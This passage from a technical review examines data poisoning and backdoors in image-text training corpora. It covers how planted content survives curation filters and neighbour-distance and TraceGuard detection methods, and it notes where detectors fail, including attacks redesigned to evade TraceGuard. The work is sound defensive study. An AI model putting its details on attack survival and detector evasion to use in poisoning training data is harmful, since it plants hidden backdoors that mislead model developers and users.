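Rewriting captions should work well against poison that depends on a false caption. If a picture of a dog contains a trigger and has the caption "teapot", changing the caption to "dog" keeps the model from learning to associate the trigger with teapots. Rewriting does not remove a hidden logo from an image, and it would probably leave clean-label poison intact, because those captions were already correct. The captioning model may also have learned a backdoor that makes it write the attacker's caption whenever an image contains the trigger.

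### Planted text in a full curation pipeline

No published study appears to have followed planted image-text pairs through a complete curation pipeline. The nearest test concerns text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would end up in a language model's training data. To simulate this, they replaced comments in saved copies of web pages, then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open text corpus.

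They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that contained them, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% survived filtering. Multiplying the three stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%,

which is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%).

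The filters removed 94.5% of the poison, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. The survival rates were thus 5.5% and 7.2%, so the factor in the odds rule is 0.055/0.072, or about 0.76. Filtering reduced the number of planted comments 18-fold, but reduced their odds relative to ordinary comments by only about a quarter. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between planted and ordinary comments in extraction and quality filtering.

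The lower count still means an attacker has to target more pages. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages. Adding a deduplication step didn't change how many planted comments survived, and repeatedly revising the comments with a language model didn't significantly improve their survival.

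Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting by having a language model paraphrase the poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, trigger strings in 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting was therefore much better at removing artificial patterns than false statements in ordinary language.

These results apply only partly to image-text corpora. The text filters evaluated whole web pages, in which the planted comment averaged 37.5 words and the rest was genuine. An image-text filter evaluates each pair separately, so poisoned pairs whose caption doesn't match the image should be easier to remove. The language model paraphrased false claims, but a captioning model given only the image can't paraphrase a false caption. If it is also given the original alt-text, false statements might survive more often. The estimates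 also come from simulation with a single pipeline, and other filters could give quite different rates.

### When the filter model has learned the poison

We have assumed so far that the filter model is clean, but it may not be, because developers train filter models on web data too. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) reports that poisoned pairs become inseparable from clean ones after one pass of ordinary CLIP training. By then the model has learned to match the false captions to their images, so it gives the poisoned pairs high CLIP scores. A filter trained on the same poison would probably keep the poisoned pairs while removing most clean ones. That is close to the worst case in the example above, where the poisoned share rises from 0.01% to 0.033%.

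However, that finding concerns the model under attack, not a separate model used as a filter. Fang and colleagues' experiment with unfiltered web pairs doesn't settle the question either, because it included no planted pairs.

The closest direct test is partly reassuring. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a defence for ordinary image classifiers that uses CLIP to help separate poisoned images from clean ones, and tests it with a deliberately backdoored CLIP model. CLIP's trigger differed from the one in the classifier's training data in one test and matched it in two others, once with a different target class and once with the same one. In all three tests, the defence removed the classifier's backdoor without passing on CLIP's own. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly when the triggers matched.

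But this defence also uses the suspect classifier's own predictions, and their uncertainty helped reveal the trigger, which was a simple fixed pattern. A plain CLIP-score filter has no second model. Subtler triggers might also have gone undetected by both models.

Nobody appears to have planted poison in the training data of a CLIP-score filter, used that filter on a web corpus, and counted the poisoned pairs it kept. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since counting the poisoned pairs doesn't require training a final model. Fang and colleagues estimate that training their own filter took less than a fiftieth of the total compute for CLIP training.

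## Detecting poisoned images by how isolated they are

A filter trained on a poisoned corpus may give the poisoned pairs high scores and keep them. Huang and colleagues exploit this weakness by deliberately training a CLIP model on the suspect corpus, so that it learns any backdoor there. They then look for images whose vectors lie unusually far from those of other images. The captions affect the training, but the score depends only on the image vectors, so it doesn't matter that the model has learned to match the false captions to their images.

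### From a suspect corpus to a score

After training, the model turns every image in the corpus into a vector. The detector draws a random batch of these vectors and finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each one within the batch. An image's *k*-distance, *d*ₖ, is the distance from its vector to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A large *k*-distance means the image has few others near it.

The *k*-distance alone would be a crude measure, because some regions of the vector space are thinly populated for everybody. The detector therefore divides an image's *k*-distance by that of each of its neighbours and averages the results. This is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). For an image *q* whose *k* nearest neighbours are the images *o*,

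SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*ₖ(*q*) / *d*ₖ(*o*).

A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 means the image is isolated. The older local outlier factor makes the same comparison but averages over a further layer of neighbours. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* that this extra averaging gives a smoother density estimate but requires more computation.

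Suppose that the vectors have only one coordinate, that five clean images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that a poisoned image lies at 10. Let *k* be 2. The poisoned image's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, at distances of 6 and 7, so its *k*-distance is 7. The image at 4 has a *k*-distance of 2 and the one at 3 has a *k*-distance of 1. The poisoned image's score is

½ × (7/2 + 7/1) = 5.25.

The clean images score between 0.75 and 2, so the poisoned one is easy to pick out.

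Adding two more poisoned images, at 10.1 and 10.2, makes the three poisoned images each other's nearest neighbours. The score of the one at 10 drops from 5.25 to 1.5, and the one at 10.1 scores only 0.5. Neither score stands out from those of the clean images, although the group is as far from them as before.

### Why the batches have to be random

Poisoning tends to produce this kind of group. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoored model gives images with the trigger similar vectors even if they show different things. If the detector searched all of CC3M for neighbours, a few hundred poisoned images would be one another's neighbours, and none would look isolated.

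Random batches break the group up. At a poisoned share of 0.01%, each of the other 1,023 images in a batch of 1,024 is clean with a probability of 0.9999. The chance that all of them are clean is

0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90,

so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away.

Huang and colleagues ran the detector with batches of 2,048 and *k* = 16. If 0.01% of images are poisoned, a poisoned image is the only one in its batch about 81% of the time. The detector doesn't require this, because sixteen other poisoned images would have to land in the same batch to fill the image's neighbourhood. The average number is 0.2 at a share of 0.01%, and only about 2 at 0.1%.

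A clean image of an unusual subject may also be the only one of its kind in a batch. The Pomsky photograph would rarely share a batch with another Pomsky, but it often would with other dogs, and the model gives all of them fairly similar vectors. A learned trigger partly overrides what the picture shows, so a poisoned image's vector is plausibly not close to those of the dogs or anything else. Clean pictures that are unlike the rest of the batch can still get high isolation scores.

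Using batches also greatly reduces computation. Comparing each of 2.3 million images with the 2,047 others in its batch takes about 4.7 billion distance calculations, while comparing every image with every other would take over 5 trillion. Doubling the corpus would double the number of calculations with batches and quadruple it without them.

### Allowing for dimension

SLOF compares distances, but isolation is a matter of density, the number of images in a given volume. How density changes with distance depends on the dimension. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, and in *m* dimensions the factor is 2 to the power *m*. A *k*-distance 20% larger than the neighbours' therefore gives a SLOF of 1.2 in both two and ten dimensions, although the density is 1.44 times lower in two dimensions and about 6.2 times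 lower in ten.

Anderberg and colleagues use the local intrinsic dimension, which measures how quickly the number of data points grows as a sphere around one point expands. If doubling the radius takes in eight times as many points, the local dimension is 3, regardless of how many coordinates the vectors have. Images of birthday cards might differ in only a few ways and so have a low local dimension, even in a space of hundreds of coordinates, while street scenes vary in many more ways and have a higher one.

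Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) estimates the local dimension around each neighbour from the distances to that neighbour's own neighbours. It raises each distance ratio to the power of this dimension before averaging, so the same gap counts for more where the data vary in many directions. On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, Anderberg and colleagues found that DAO significantly outperformed SLOF, the original local outlier factor and the plain *k*-distance. Its advantage was greatest where the local dimension varied most within a dataset. The datasets were general tests of outlier detection and did not include poisoned image-text corpora.

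### Poison that is no longer rare

Huang and colleagues report that detection still works when poison makes up 10% of the corpus. This seems to contradict the argument from rarity, but detection at that level needed a larger *k*. A batch of 2,048 would contain about 205 poisoned images, each with far more than 16 others close by. In the appendix, setting *k* to 16 reduced SLOF's accuracy measure to 63%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, and setting *k* to 256 restored it.

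The larger value works because a poisoned image's 256 neighbours can't all be poisoned. Around 204 would be poisoned, each contributing a ratio of about 1, and around 52 would be clean. The clean neighbours are in denser regions, so they pull the average above 1.

The claim about a 10% share therefore depends on choosing *k* to suit the amount of poison, which the curator doesn't know. The tests behind it also used only the patch trigger. As a rough guide, *k* should exceed the number of poisoned images expected in a batch. With batches of 2,048, the default *k* = 16 meets this condition until the poisoned share reaches about 0.8%. In a corpus of 2.3 million pairs, that share is about 18,000 pairs, many times what a backdoor needs, so the default suits the likely case. A curator who suspects more poison can score the same vectors again with a larger *k*, without training another model.

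### Results on CC3M

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on ten attack settings in their 2.3 million CC3M pairs. Eight were the single attacks whose success they had also measured, and the other two put several triggers into one corpus. They trained two models for each setting, one with ResNet-50 and one with ViT-B/16.

They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC) of poison recall plotted against the clean removal rate. Both rates rise as a curator lowers the score at which an image counts as suspicious. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 100% and random guessing has 50%.

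With ResNet-50, most values lay between 97% and 99.9%. They were lower with ViT-B/16, down to about 71% for the clean-label attack.

That low value probably has more to do with the model having barely learned the trigger than with crowding. The same attack seldom succeeded on ViT-B/16, and if a trigger doesn't change how the model classifies an image, there is no obvious reason it would move the image's vector away from the clean ones. Crowding was unlikely to matter much because the clean-label poison made up 0.07% of the corpus, so a poisoned image would share its batch with only one or two other poisoned images.

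If so, the detector mainly misses poison that isn't working. Leaving those pairs in the corpus still isn't entirely safe, because a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn from them what the first model did not.

Older detectors look for other signs of poisoning. Ordinary classifiers tend to learn backdoor examples first, so Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags examples whose loss falls unusually early. Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that reproduces the model's output, which in a backdoored image may be just the trigger. The component borrowed from SafeCLIP, a method for training CLIP safely, separates pairs by how well the image and caption agree.

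Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for ordinary classifiers can fail on CLIP. ABL might fail because the loss on a pair in CLIP training depends on the other captions in its batch, and because many clean pairs with distinctive captions are also easy to learn. SafeCLIP's test has a different problem once training is complete, because the model then matches the poisoned images to their captions. Measuring distances between images avoids both problems and doesn't require the trigger to be small.

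Scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. Two of the methods in the comparison took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. Cognitive Distillation has to solve a small optimization problem for every image, while the distance-based detectors need only one vector per image and a search within each batch.

### The cost of training first

Those 15 minutes don't include training the CLIP model, which Huang and colleagues put at about 100 GPU hours for each attack, compared with one GPU hour for the scoring. If the curator was going to train a model on the corpus anyway, getting the vectors takes almost no extra computation, but that model has already been trained on the poisoned images, so a clean model requires a second training run.

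Training a smaller model or using only part of the corpus would save money, but either could make the method fail. A very small model may never learn the backdoor. A random tenth of a corpus with 300 poisoned pairs would contain about 30 of them, perhaps too few for the model to learn the trigger. Its vectors would then not help find the other 270. The curator also can't use a model trained on clean data, because nothing in its training would lead it to place images with an unknown trigger apart from the rest.

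On their project's web page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues describe the method as suitable for datasets of millions to billions of samples, but their experiments go only into the millions. Besides CC3M, they tested it on CC12M and RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit. CC12M and RedCaps each have about 12 million pairs at full size.

The claim is reasonable in terms of computing time. At the rate measured on CC3M, scoring all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B would take about 2,500 GPU hours, a small fraction of one training run at DataComp's largest scale. It is unknown whether the detector would be as accurate on LAION-5B. A fixed number of poisoned pairs would be even rarer in each batch, which helps detection, but nobody has shown that a small group of pairs among billions affects the vectors as distinctly as in CC3M.

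### What a high AUC leaves behind

A detector with an AUC of 99% can still raise tens of thousands of false alarms. The missing 1% is the average fraction of clean images that score higher than a poisoned one, so multiplying it by the size of the corpus gives the average number of clean images ranked above each poisoned image. Assuming for illustration that the detector performs equally well on both corpora, that number is about 23,000 for the 2.3 million pairs of CC3M and 58.5 million for the 5.85 billion pairs of LAION-5B.

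| AUC | Clean images ranked above a poisoned one, CC3M | The same, LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2,300 | 5.9 million |
| 99% | 23,000 | 59 million |
| 97% | 69,000 | 176 million |
| 71% | 667,000 | 1.7 billion |

When 0.01% of CC3M is poisoned, it contains only about 230 poisoned pairs. So even at the best of these values, the clean images that rank above the average poisoned image outnumber all the poisoned images ten to one.

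Very different rankings can also have nearly the same average. A detector that ranks 228 of the 230 poisoned images at the top and the other two at the bottom has an AUC of about 99%. So does one that ranks all 230 just below the most suspicious 1% of clean images. A person who checks the top 200 images would see only poisoned images with the first detector and none with the second.

The clean removal rate at a stated poison recall is more useful to a curator, and Huang and colleagues report it in their appendix for a recall of 95%. If a detector reaches that recall while flagging 1% of the clean images, it flags about 23,000 clean images along with 218 poisoned ones, so fewer than one flagged image in a hundred is poisoned.

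This would be an excellent result for cleaning a corpus. Deleting all the flagged images would cut the odds that a pair is poisoned about twentyfold and remove 1% of the clean data, although about 12 poisoned pairs would remain, enough to matter in targeted poisoning. The result would be nearly useless for deciding whether anyone has attacked the corpus without further checks, because a clean corpus would have almost as many flagged images.

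Some of those alarms would at least be for bad data. On their project page, Huang and colleagues report that the detector also flags unpoisoned pairs whose image and caption don't match, such as placeholder pictures that replaced lost originals. It led them to a repeated picture of a birthday cake that acts as an unintentional backdoor in the CC3M corpus, where no poison had been planted.

### A poor result in another comparison

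In the preprint that tested CLIP-score filtering against 19 attack configurations, Li and colleagues also ran the detector from Huang and colleagues. It performed badly, removing on average 7.41% of the poison and 3.76% of the clean examples. Against the patch backdoor, it removed 4.80% of the poison and 4.95% of the clean pairs, about the same as deleting 5% of pairs at random. For three configurations, including targeted poisoning, it removed nothing.

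By the odds rule, the detector helped in eight of the 19 configurations, slightly hurt in eight and changed nothing in three. Its best result was against Shadowcast, where it removed half of the poison and 5% of the clean examples. This is hard to reconcile with an AUC above 97%, because if a detector ranks most poison above most clean data, removing the top 5% should catch a large part of the poison.

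Some of the gap is due to differences in the attacks. The 19 configurations include attacks on text and on models that generate captions, which the detector was not built to find. ToxicTextCLIP, for instance, optimizes captions, and the detector removed none of its poison. But the original tests also included the patch backdoor and targeted poisoning, so the choice of attacks can't explain the whole gap.

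Li and colleagues also used smaller corpora. For the patch backdoor, they used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, less than a twentieth as many as Huang and colleagues used. A model trained on so few pairs may produce poor vectors, though the patch attack did work on it.

Another possible explanation is the encoder that produced the vectors. Li and colleagues say they used official code where it was available, but they don't state which encoder they used for this detector. They study filtering with public encoders, before the final model exists. If they used such an encoder here, it had never learned the trigger, so the detector would have had little to find in its vectors.

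Another experiment in the preprint shows that neighbour distances can reveal little in that situation. Li and colleagues used vectors from OpenAI's CLIP model, which had not been trained on the poison, to measure how densely images cluster. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean examples, this measure flagged between 3% and 7% of the poison from four attacks. It flagged 75% from the fifth, MP-Nav, whose poisoned images come from one visual neighbourhood. These attacks were stealthier than the patch, so the experiment doesn't establish why the detector failed on the patch.

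The effect on the trained models is also inconclusive. The patch attack's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points after filtering with the detector, even though more than 95% of the poisoned pairs remained. Most of the changes Li and colleagues report for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests they tested it on only about eight images, so a large fall could easily be due to chance.

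Until someone repeats both sets of tests with the same corpus, attacks and encoder, the high AUC values are best read as showing how well the method can work when the model has clearly learned the poison. A curator who wants to rely on the method could plant a known trigger in a copy of the corpus, train a model on that copy and check whether the method finds the planted images.

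## Detecting poisoned pairs by patterns across the whole corpus

The neighbour-distance detector needs a model trained on the suspect corpus and scores only the images. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues described in a preprint in September 2026, works before training and compares captions as well. In its main tests it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs, but those tests used poisoned shares well above 0.01%, and the method often failed when the conditions changed.

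### Why poisoned pairs resemble one another

A few hundred poisoned pairs can change a model trained on millions only if they all push it in the same direction. Pushes in unrelated directions largely cancel, as the errors in careless captions do. The average of 300 equal pushes in random directions is only about 1/√300 (6%) the size of a single push, while the average of 300 in the same direction is full size. So even if every pair looks plausible on its own, an attacker has to keep the pairs related to one another or lose most of the effect.

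Li and colleagues put this into an approximate formula. For a pattern that many poisoned pairs share, such as a trigger or a phrase,

effect ≈ poisoned share × fraction of poisoned pairs with the pattern × their average push toward the attacker's goal.

If the attack works, and the terms left out of the approximation are too small to produce it alone, at least one pattern must have a sizeable effect. A curator can't compute the push, because it depends on a model that hasn't been trained yet. TraceGuard instead measures the relationships that a common push is likely to produce between pairs. It gets its vectors from OpenAI's public ViT-B/32 CLIP model, without further training.

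Li and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is an assumption. The formula implies that the poisoned pairs act together, but a public model's vectors won't necessarily reflect this. To test the assumption, they made weaker versions of five attacks with the same number of poisoned pairs. The stronger the attack, the further its pairs moved from clean ones on TraceGuard's measurements. But the link is loose. For Text-Guided Backdoor, no measurement had a correlation above 0.26 with the estimated push of individual pairs, yet TraceGuard found all of that attack's poisoned pairs.

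### Six measurements

The first two measurements are the two directions of neighbour support, which asks whether pairs with similar images also have similar captions, and the reverse. Let *c*ᵢ be the caption vector of pair *i*, scaled to length 1. TraceGuard finds the *k* pairs whose images are most similar to image *i* and averages the similarity of their captions to caption *i*:

support(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ *c*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ,

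where *j* runs over those *k* neighbours. The other direction starts from the *k* most similar captions and averages the similarity of their images. Li and colleagues set *k* to 10.

Suppose *k* is 3 and a planted pair joins a picture of a dog to the caption "a photo of a banana". The three images nearest to the picture show other dogs and have accurate captions. If the banana caption has similarities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 with those captions, the support is 0.20. An accurate caption for the same picture might have similarities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, giving a support of 0.70. In the other direction, the captions nearest to the banana caption also mention bananas. Their images show either real bananas or, in other planted pairs, boats and streets, and none of them looks much like the dog.

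Checking support in only one direction can miss targeted poisoning. If an attacker plants 200 copies of one image with similar false captions, each copy's ten nearest images are other copies, so its image-to-text support is high. The text-to-image direction can still reveal the mismatch if the caption's neighbours include accurate captions about the same subject.

The third measurement, neighbour disagreement, is the distance between two sets of pairs that TraceGuard reaches from the same starting pair. It finds one set by moving to pairs with similar images and then to pairs with captions similar to theirs, and the other by taking these steps in reverse order. From the planted pair, starting with images leads to other dogs, while starting with captions leads to bananas. From a correctly captioned dog image, both orders tend to lead to dogs.

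The image-text support gap measures how much similarity to the same neighbours drops when the comparison switches from images to captions, or from captions to images. If the dog image has an average similarity of 0.80 to its nearest images, the gap is 0.60 with the banana caption and 0.10 with the correct one. TraceGuard computes the gap in both directions and keeps the larger one.

The other two measurements concern wording. Text-span frequency is the share of the corpus that contains the most common short phrase in the caption. Text-span erasure gain is the largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase in the caption. If the caption on an image of a dog is accurate except for the word "banana", and deleting that word raises support the most, from 0.50 to 0.70, the gain is 0.20.

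No single measurement works against every attack. With a cut-off that flags 5% of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison but 9% of the Text-Guided Backdoor poison. Text-span frequency caught all of the Text-Guided Backdoor poison but 2% of the Shadowcast poison. The best measurement for BadCLIP caught 28% of its poison.

### From rankings to a removal list

TraceGuard ranks the pairs on each measurement and combines these ranks into five rankings. The first combines the two directions of neighbour support, so a pair ranks high only if its support is low in both. The second combines erasure gain with phrase frequency, and the third combines erasure gain with the support gap. Both use the more suspicious of a pair's two ranks. The fourth uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the fifth uses each pair's most suspicious rank on any measurement.

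TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings have each pair in their top 10%. A poisoned pair should stand out in several rankings, while an unusual but clean pair may stand out in just one. TraceGuard selects the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and chooses a cutoff in that ranking.

To choose the cut, it tries eleven fractions of the corpus, from 1% to 70%. For each fraction *p*, the contrast *C* is the average count inside the selected group minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard chooses the fraction with the largest value of

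*p* × (*C* − 2),

among those with a contrast of at least 1. Suppose the top 2% have an average count of 4.5, the top 5% an average of 4.0 and the top 10% an average of 2.7. The average over the whole corpus is 0.5, because each of the five rankings places a tenth of the pairs in its top tenth. The contrasts are then about 4.08, 3.68 and 2.44, and the formula gives 0.042, 0.084 and 0.044, so TraceGuard selects the top 5%. If no fraction reaches a contrast of 1, it selects the top 1%.

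This first selection can be poor. For MP-Nav, it contained 5% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones. TraceGuard therefore searches the selection for phrases that recur there but are uncommon in the corpus, and builds an alternative list of every pair that contains them. If it finds no such phrases, it checks whether the measured values drop sharply after a small group at the top of a ranking. The alternative with the highest contrast replaces the first selection if that contrast is at least 1. For MP-Nav, the final list contained all the poisoned pairs and 4.4% of the clean ones.

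The curator never has to estimate what fraction of the corpus is poisoned. But the procedure always produces a removal list, even if the corpus contains no poison.

### Results in 19 attack settings

The table gives each method's average poison recall, followed by its average clean removal rate. The group averages are calculated from the results that Li and colleagues report for each attack.

| Settings | TraceGuard | VDC | Neighbour distance |
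|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pretraining (8) | 98.7% / 4.5% | 75.1% / 32.0% | 4.1% / 3.2% |
| Fine-tuning of vision-language models (9) | 97.9% / 6.3% | 22.7% / 15.3% | 11.0% / 4.5% |
| Encoder transfer (2) | 100% / 5.0% | 43.0% / 22.0% | 4.5% / 2.5% |
| All 19 | 98.4% / 5.4% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 7.4% / 3.8% |

The preprint counts Text-Guided Backdoor among the eight pretraining settings, although that attack fine-tunes a search model. For encoder transfer, Li and colleagues took poison designed for image-only training and captioned the images with their class names. TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%. At worst, it removed 16.2% of the clean data, in a fine-tuning setting.

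Most of these settings provide little evidence about a web corpus, since only five use web captions, all from a 100,000-pair part of CC3M. On four of those five, a plain CLIP-score filter caught almost as much poison as TraceGuard (97.2% on average, compared with 97.6%) and removed about as many clean pairs. On the fifth, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught all the poison and the CLIP-score filter caught about a quarter, so the evidence for preferring TraceGuard on web pairs comes largely from one attack.

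### Asking a vision-language model

Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC), the second-best method by average recall, questions a vision-language model about each image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*VDC*, 2023) designed it for labelled images, where it can find both planted and accidental errors. For the label "airplane", a language model writes questions such as whether the object is designed to fly. A vision-language model answers them from the image and also responds to general prompts, such as a request for a brief description. VDC then removes the image if the fraction of answers that fit the label is below a set threshold.

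VDC checks only whether the label fits the picture, so the kind of trigger should hardly matter. Tests by Zhu and colleagues support this. With six triggers and about 9% of the data poisoned, VDC caught 99.9% of the poison in CIFAR-10 but also removed 2.75% of the clean images. In a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 99.9% and removed 1.55%. Some competing detectors caught nearly everything with one trigger and almost nothing with another. All six attacks gave the altered images false labels, however, so these tests don't show how well VDC detects clean-label poison.

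VDC did much worse in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where it caught over 89% of the poisoned pairs from four of the five CC3M attacks but also removed 31% of the clean pairs. A caption is harder to check than a label from a short fixed list, because it can be vague, mention things outside the frame or name a person the model can't recognize. Human raters judged about 90% of CC3M's captions to fit their images well, so VDC probably rejected many pairs that people would accept.

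It also caught only 32% of the targeted poisoning in CC3M, about as much as removing 31% of all pairs at random would catch. This is odd, since the false captions should be easy to spot. The preprint doesn't explain the result, but the vision-language model may have misread the one image that all the planted pairs share, and so made the same mistake on every pair.

In five of the 19 settings, VDC increased the poisoned share of the data because it removed a larger fraction of the clean examples than of the poison. The clearest case was MP-Nav, where it removed 23% of the clean examples and no poison, raising the ratio of poisoned to clean examples by about 31%. If an attack's poisoned images match their text, checking each pair for agreement can't detect it.

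### The conflict over neighbour distances

The comparison is least convincing for the neighbour-distance detector. Its 4.8% recall on the patch backdoor was no better than chance, although Huang and colleagues had detected the same kind of backdoor almost perfectly. The preprint's appendices don't state the encoder, the batch size or the cut-off that Li and colleagues used for this detector.

The poisoned share probably isn't the reason. In the main comparison, TraceGuard removed 5% of the CC3M corpus with BadCLIP++. If it removed the same share of this corpus, its two rates imply about 500 poisoned pairs in 100,000, or 0.5%. That is 50 times the share in the original test of the patch on ResNet-50, but below the roughly 0.8% that the detector's default settings should tolerate.

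A badly chosen cut-off doesn't explain the result either, because a working detector that flags about 5% of the corpus would catch far more than 5% of the poisoned pairs. But the three settings where the detector removed nothing suggest a different cut-off or a failed run.

The encoder remains the most likely cause of the chance-level result. Huang and colleagues specify a "CLIP encoder trained on these images" in the instructions published with their code. Li and colleagues assume that the curator filters before training the final model, and their own method uses a public encoder. If they also used a public encoder for the neighbour-distance detector, it should perform at chance level, because that encoder had never learned the trigger.

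This explanation for the difference between the two studies is unconfirmed. Testing it would take one more run, with an encoder trained on the same 100,000 poisoned pairs. Until someone does that, the comparison can't show that TraceGuard is the better detector for a curator who can train a model first.

### Changing the amount of poison

TraceGuard's results changed abruptly when Li and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs in their tests of BadCLIP++. At each of the four shares they tested between zero and 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the corpus but no poisoned pairs, so the odds that a remaining pair was poisoned rose by about 11%. At 20%, it caught every poisoned pair.

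That contradicts the main comparison, in which TraceGuard caught every poisoned pair from the same attack at a share of about 0.3%. For the later test, Li and colleagues drew new samples of clean and poisoned pairs, and they don't say how large the new corpora were. They report the failure but don't explain why the two results differ. A different sample of clean pairs alone may have changed which ranking TraceGuard used. If so, a curator can't assume the good result will hold for a new corpus.

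More poison didn't always make detection easier. Concept-Guided Backdoor and TokenSwap both attack models that write captions. For Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall was 100% when 10% of pairs were poisoned, but 3.4% when 20% were. For TokenSwap, when 25% of pairs were poisoned, TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair but also a third of the clean ones.

Mixing attacks caused similar failures. Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned pairs from several attacks into 100,000 pairs from CC3M. With four attacks present, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from three of them but less than 1% of the poison from BadCLIP++. With only BadCLIP++ and the patch backdoor present, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch backdoor's. TraceGuard chooses one final list instead of combining alternatives, so it can find one attack and miss another.

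### Other encoders and informed attackers

Replacing the encoder reduced recall even more. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 settings with four other public encoders and changed nothing else. Average recall fell from 98% to 72% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 67% with CLIP ResNet-50, 63% with a version of ViT-B/32 from the open-source project OpenCLIP, and 28% with SigLIP, a related model from Google. Recall for BadCLIP++ was 100% with CLIP ResNet-50 and 1% with CLIP ViT-B/16, while the results for the C² attack were almost the reverse.

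A stronger or newer encoder is therefore not a safe substitute, and the 98.4% was measured with one encoder and one set of thresholds. Li and colleagues write that they kept the thresholds fixed across attacks and used the poison labels only for evaluation, but they don't explain how they chose the thresholds. The sharp drop suggests that the thresholds suit the default encoder especially well.

They also tested versions of three attacks redesigned with full knowledge of how TraceGuard works. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the redesigned poison either remained fully detectable or lost most of its effect. TraceGuard's recall fell to 1% on some versions of BadCLIP++, but those attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. This supports the idea that poison can't hide its common pattern without becoming less effective.

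Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. Its redesigned versions reduced recall from 100% to between 13% and 29%, and at least one still worked about as well as the original. This attack's success rate varies so much between training runs that the exact loss of protection is uncertain, but detection clearly got worse. The detection method may stop working once attackers have read about it.

### Removal without any poison

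TraceGuard also removes pairs from clean corpora. When Li and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned data, it removed 5% of the pairs from CC3M, and 10% and 5% from the training and validation parts of COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written for the purpose. It also removed 5% from the CC3M corpus poisoned with BadCLIP++. A curator therefore cannot tell from the amount removed whether an attack took place.

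In a test on a mixture of equal numbers of pairs from four sources, TraceGuard removed 20% of the pairs overall, including 41% of those from CC3M but only 6% of those from COCO's validation split. The CC3M pairs looked unusual next to the others, though they were no more suspicious than before the mixing. Web corpora also mix different kinds of pages, such as stock photographs, shop listings, news pictures and personal blogs, so a curator would have to check which kinds lose the most.

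### Poison at one pair in 10,000

None of these results comes from a corpus with a poisoned share near 0.01%. If TraceGuard removed 5% of each CC3M corpus in the main comparison, its rates imply that those five settings contained roughly 0.2% to 1.5% poison, which is 20 to 150 times 0.01%. At 0.01%, a corpus of 100,000 pairs would contain only ten poisoned pairs, too few to test a backdoor meaningfully, so testing lower shares requires a larger corpus.

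Neighbour support and neighbour disagreement, two of TraceGuard's measurements, could remain informative despite the dilution. If 300 planted captions are nearly identical, each will still have ten others as its closest captions, however many clean pairs the corpus contains, and the images attached to them will still be unrelated. If the planted captions vary and mention a common object, clean captions will replace many of the planted ones among the neighbours, and the signal will weaken.

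Detection by phrase frequency should decline more. A phrase that appears in 0.5% of captions may stand out, but many ordinary phrases appear in 0.01%. The first selection is also too coarse. Its smallest size is 1% of the corpus, so if 0.01% of the corpus is poisoned, poisoned pairs could make up at most 1% of the selection. Finding them would depend on the later search for rare phrases or sharp drops. The preprint doesn't give the thresholds for that search, and Li and colleagues plan to release their code only after the paper is accepted.

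In a corpus of 3.3 million pairs with 330 poisoned ones, removing 5% would discard 165,000 pairs, at most one in 500 of them poisoned. That loss might be acceptable if the recall held up, since quality filters discard far more. But the BadCLIP++ tests with low shares of poisoned pairs show that TraceGuard can discard a tenth of a corpus and leave every poisoned pair in place. It is better suited to listing suspicious pairs for further checks than to certifying a web corpus as clean.

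Computing time would also be a problem for the largest corpora. On almost 600,000 pairs, the timed steps took about three to four hours on a machine with six Nvidia H100 processors available. Computing the vectors and first scores took 79 to 107 minutes of that, and that time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus. At the same rate, these computations alone would take one and a half to two years for LAION-5B, unless the curator spread the work over many machines.

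The missing experiment is practical for CC3M. TraceGuard doesn't require training a model, so a test with about 300 planted pairs in the full corpus of 3.3 million would take roughly a day on that machine. Repeating it with several attacks, fresh samples of poison and a second encoder would show whether the 98.4% holds at the poisoning rates that curators worry about.

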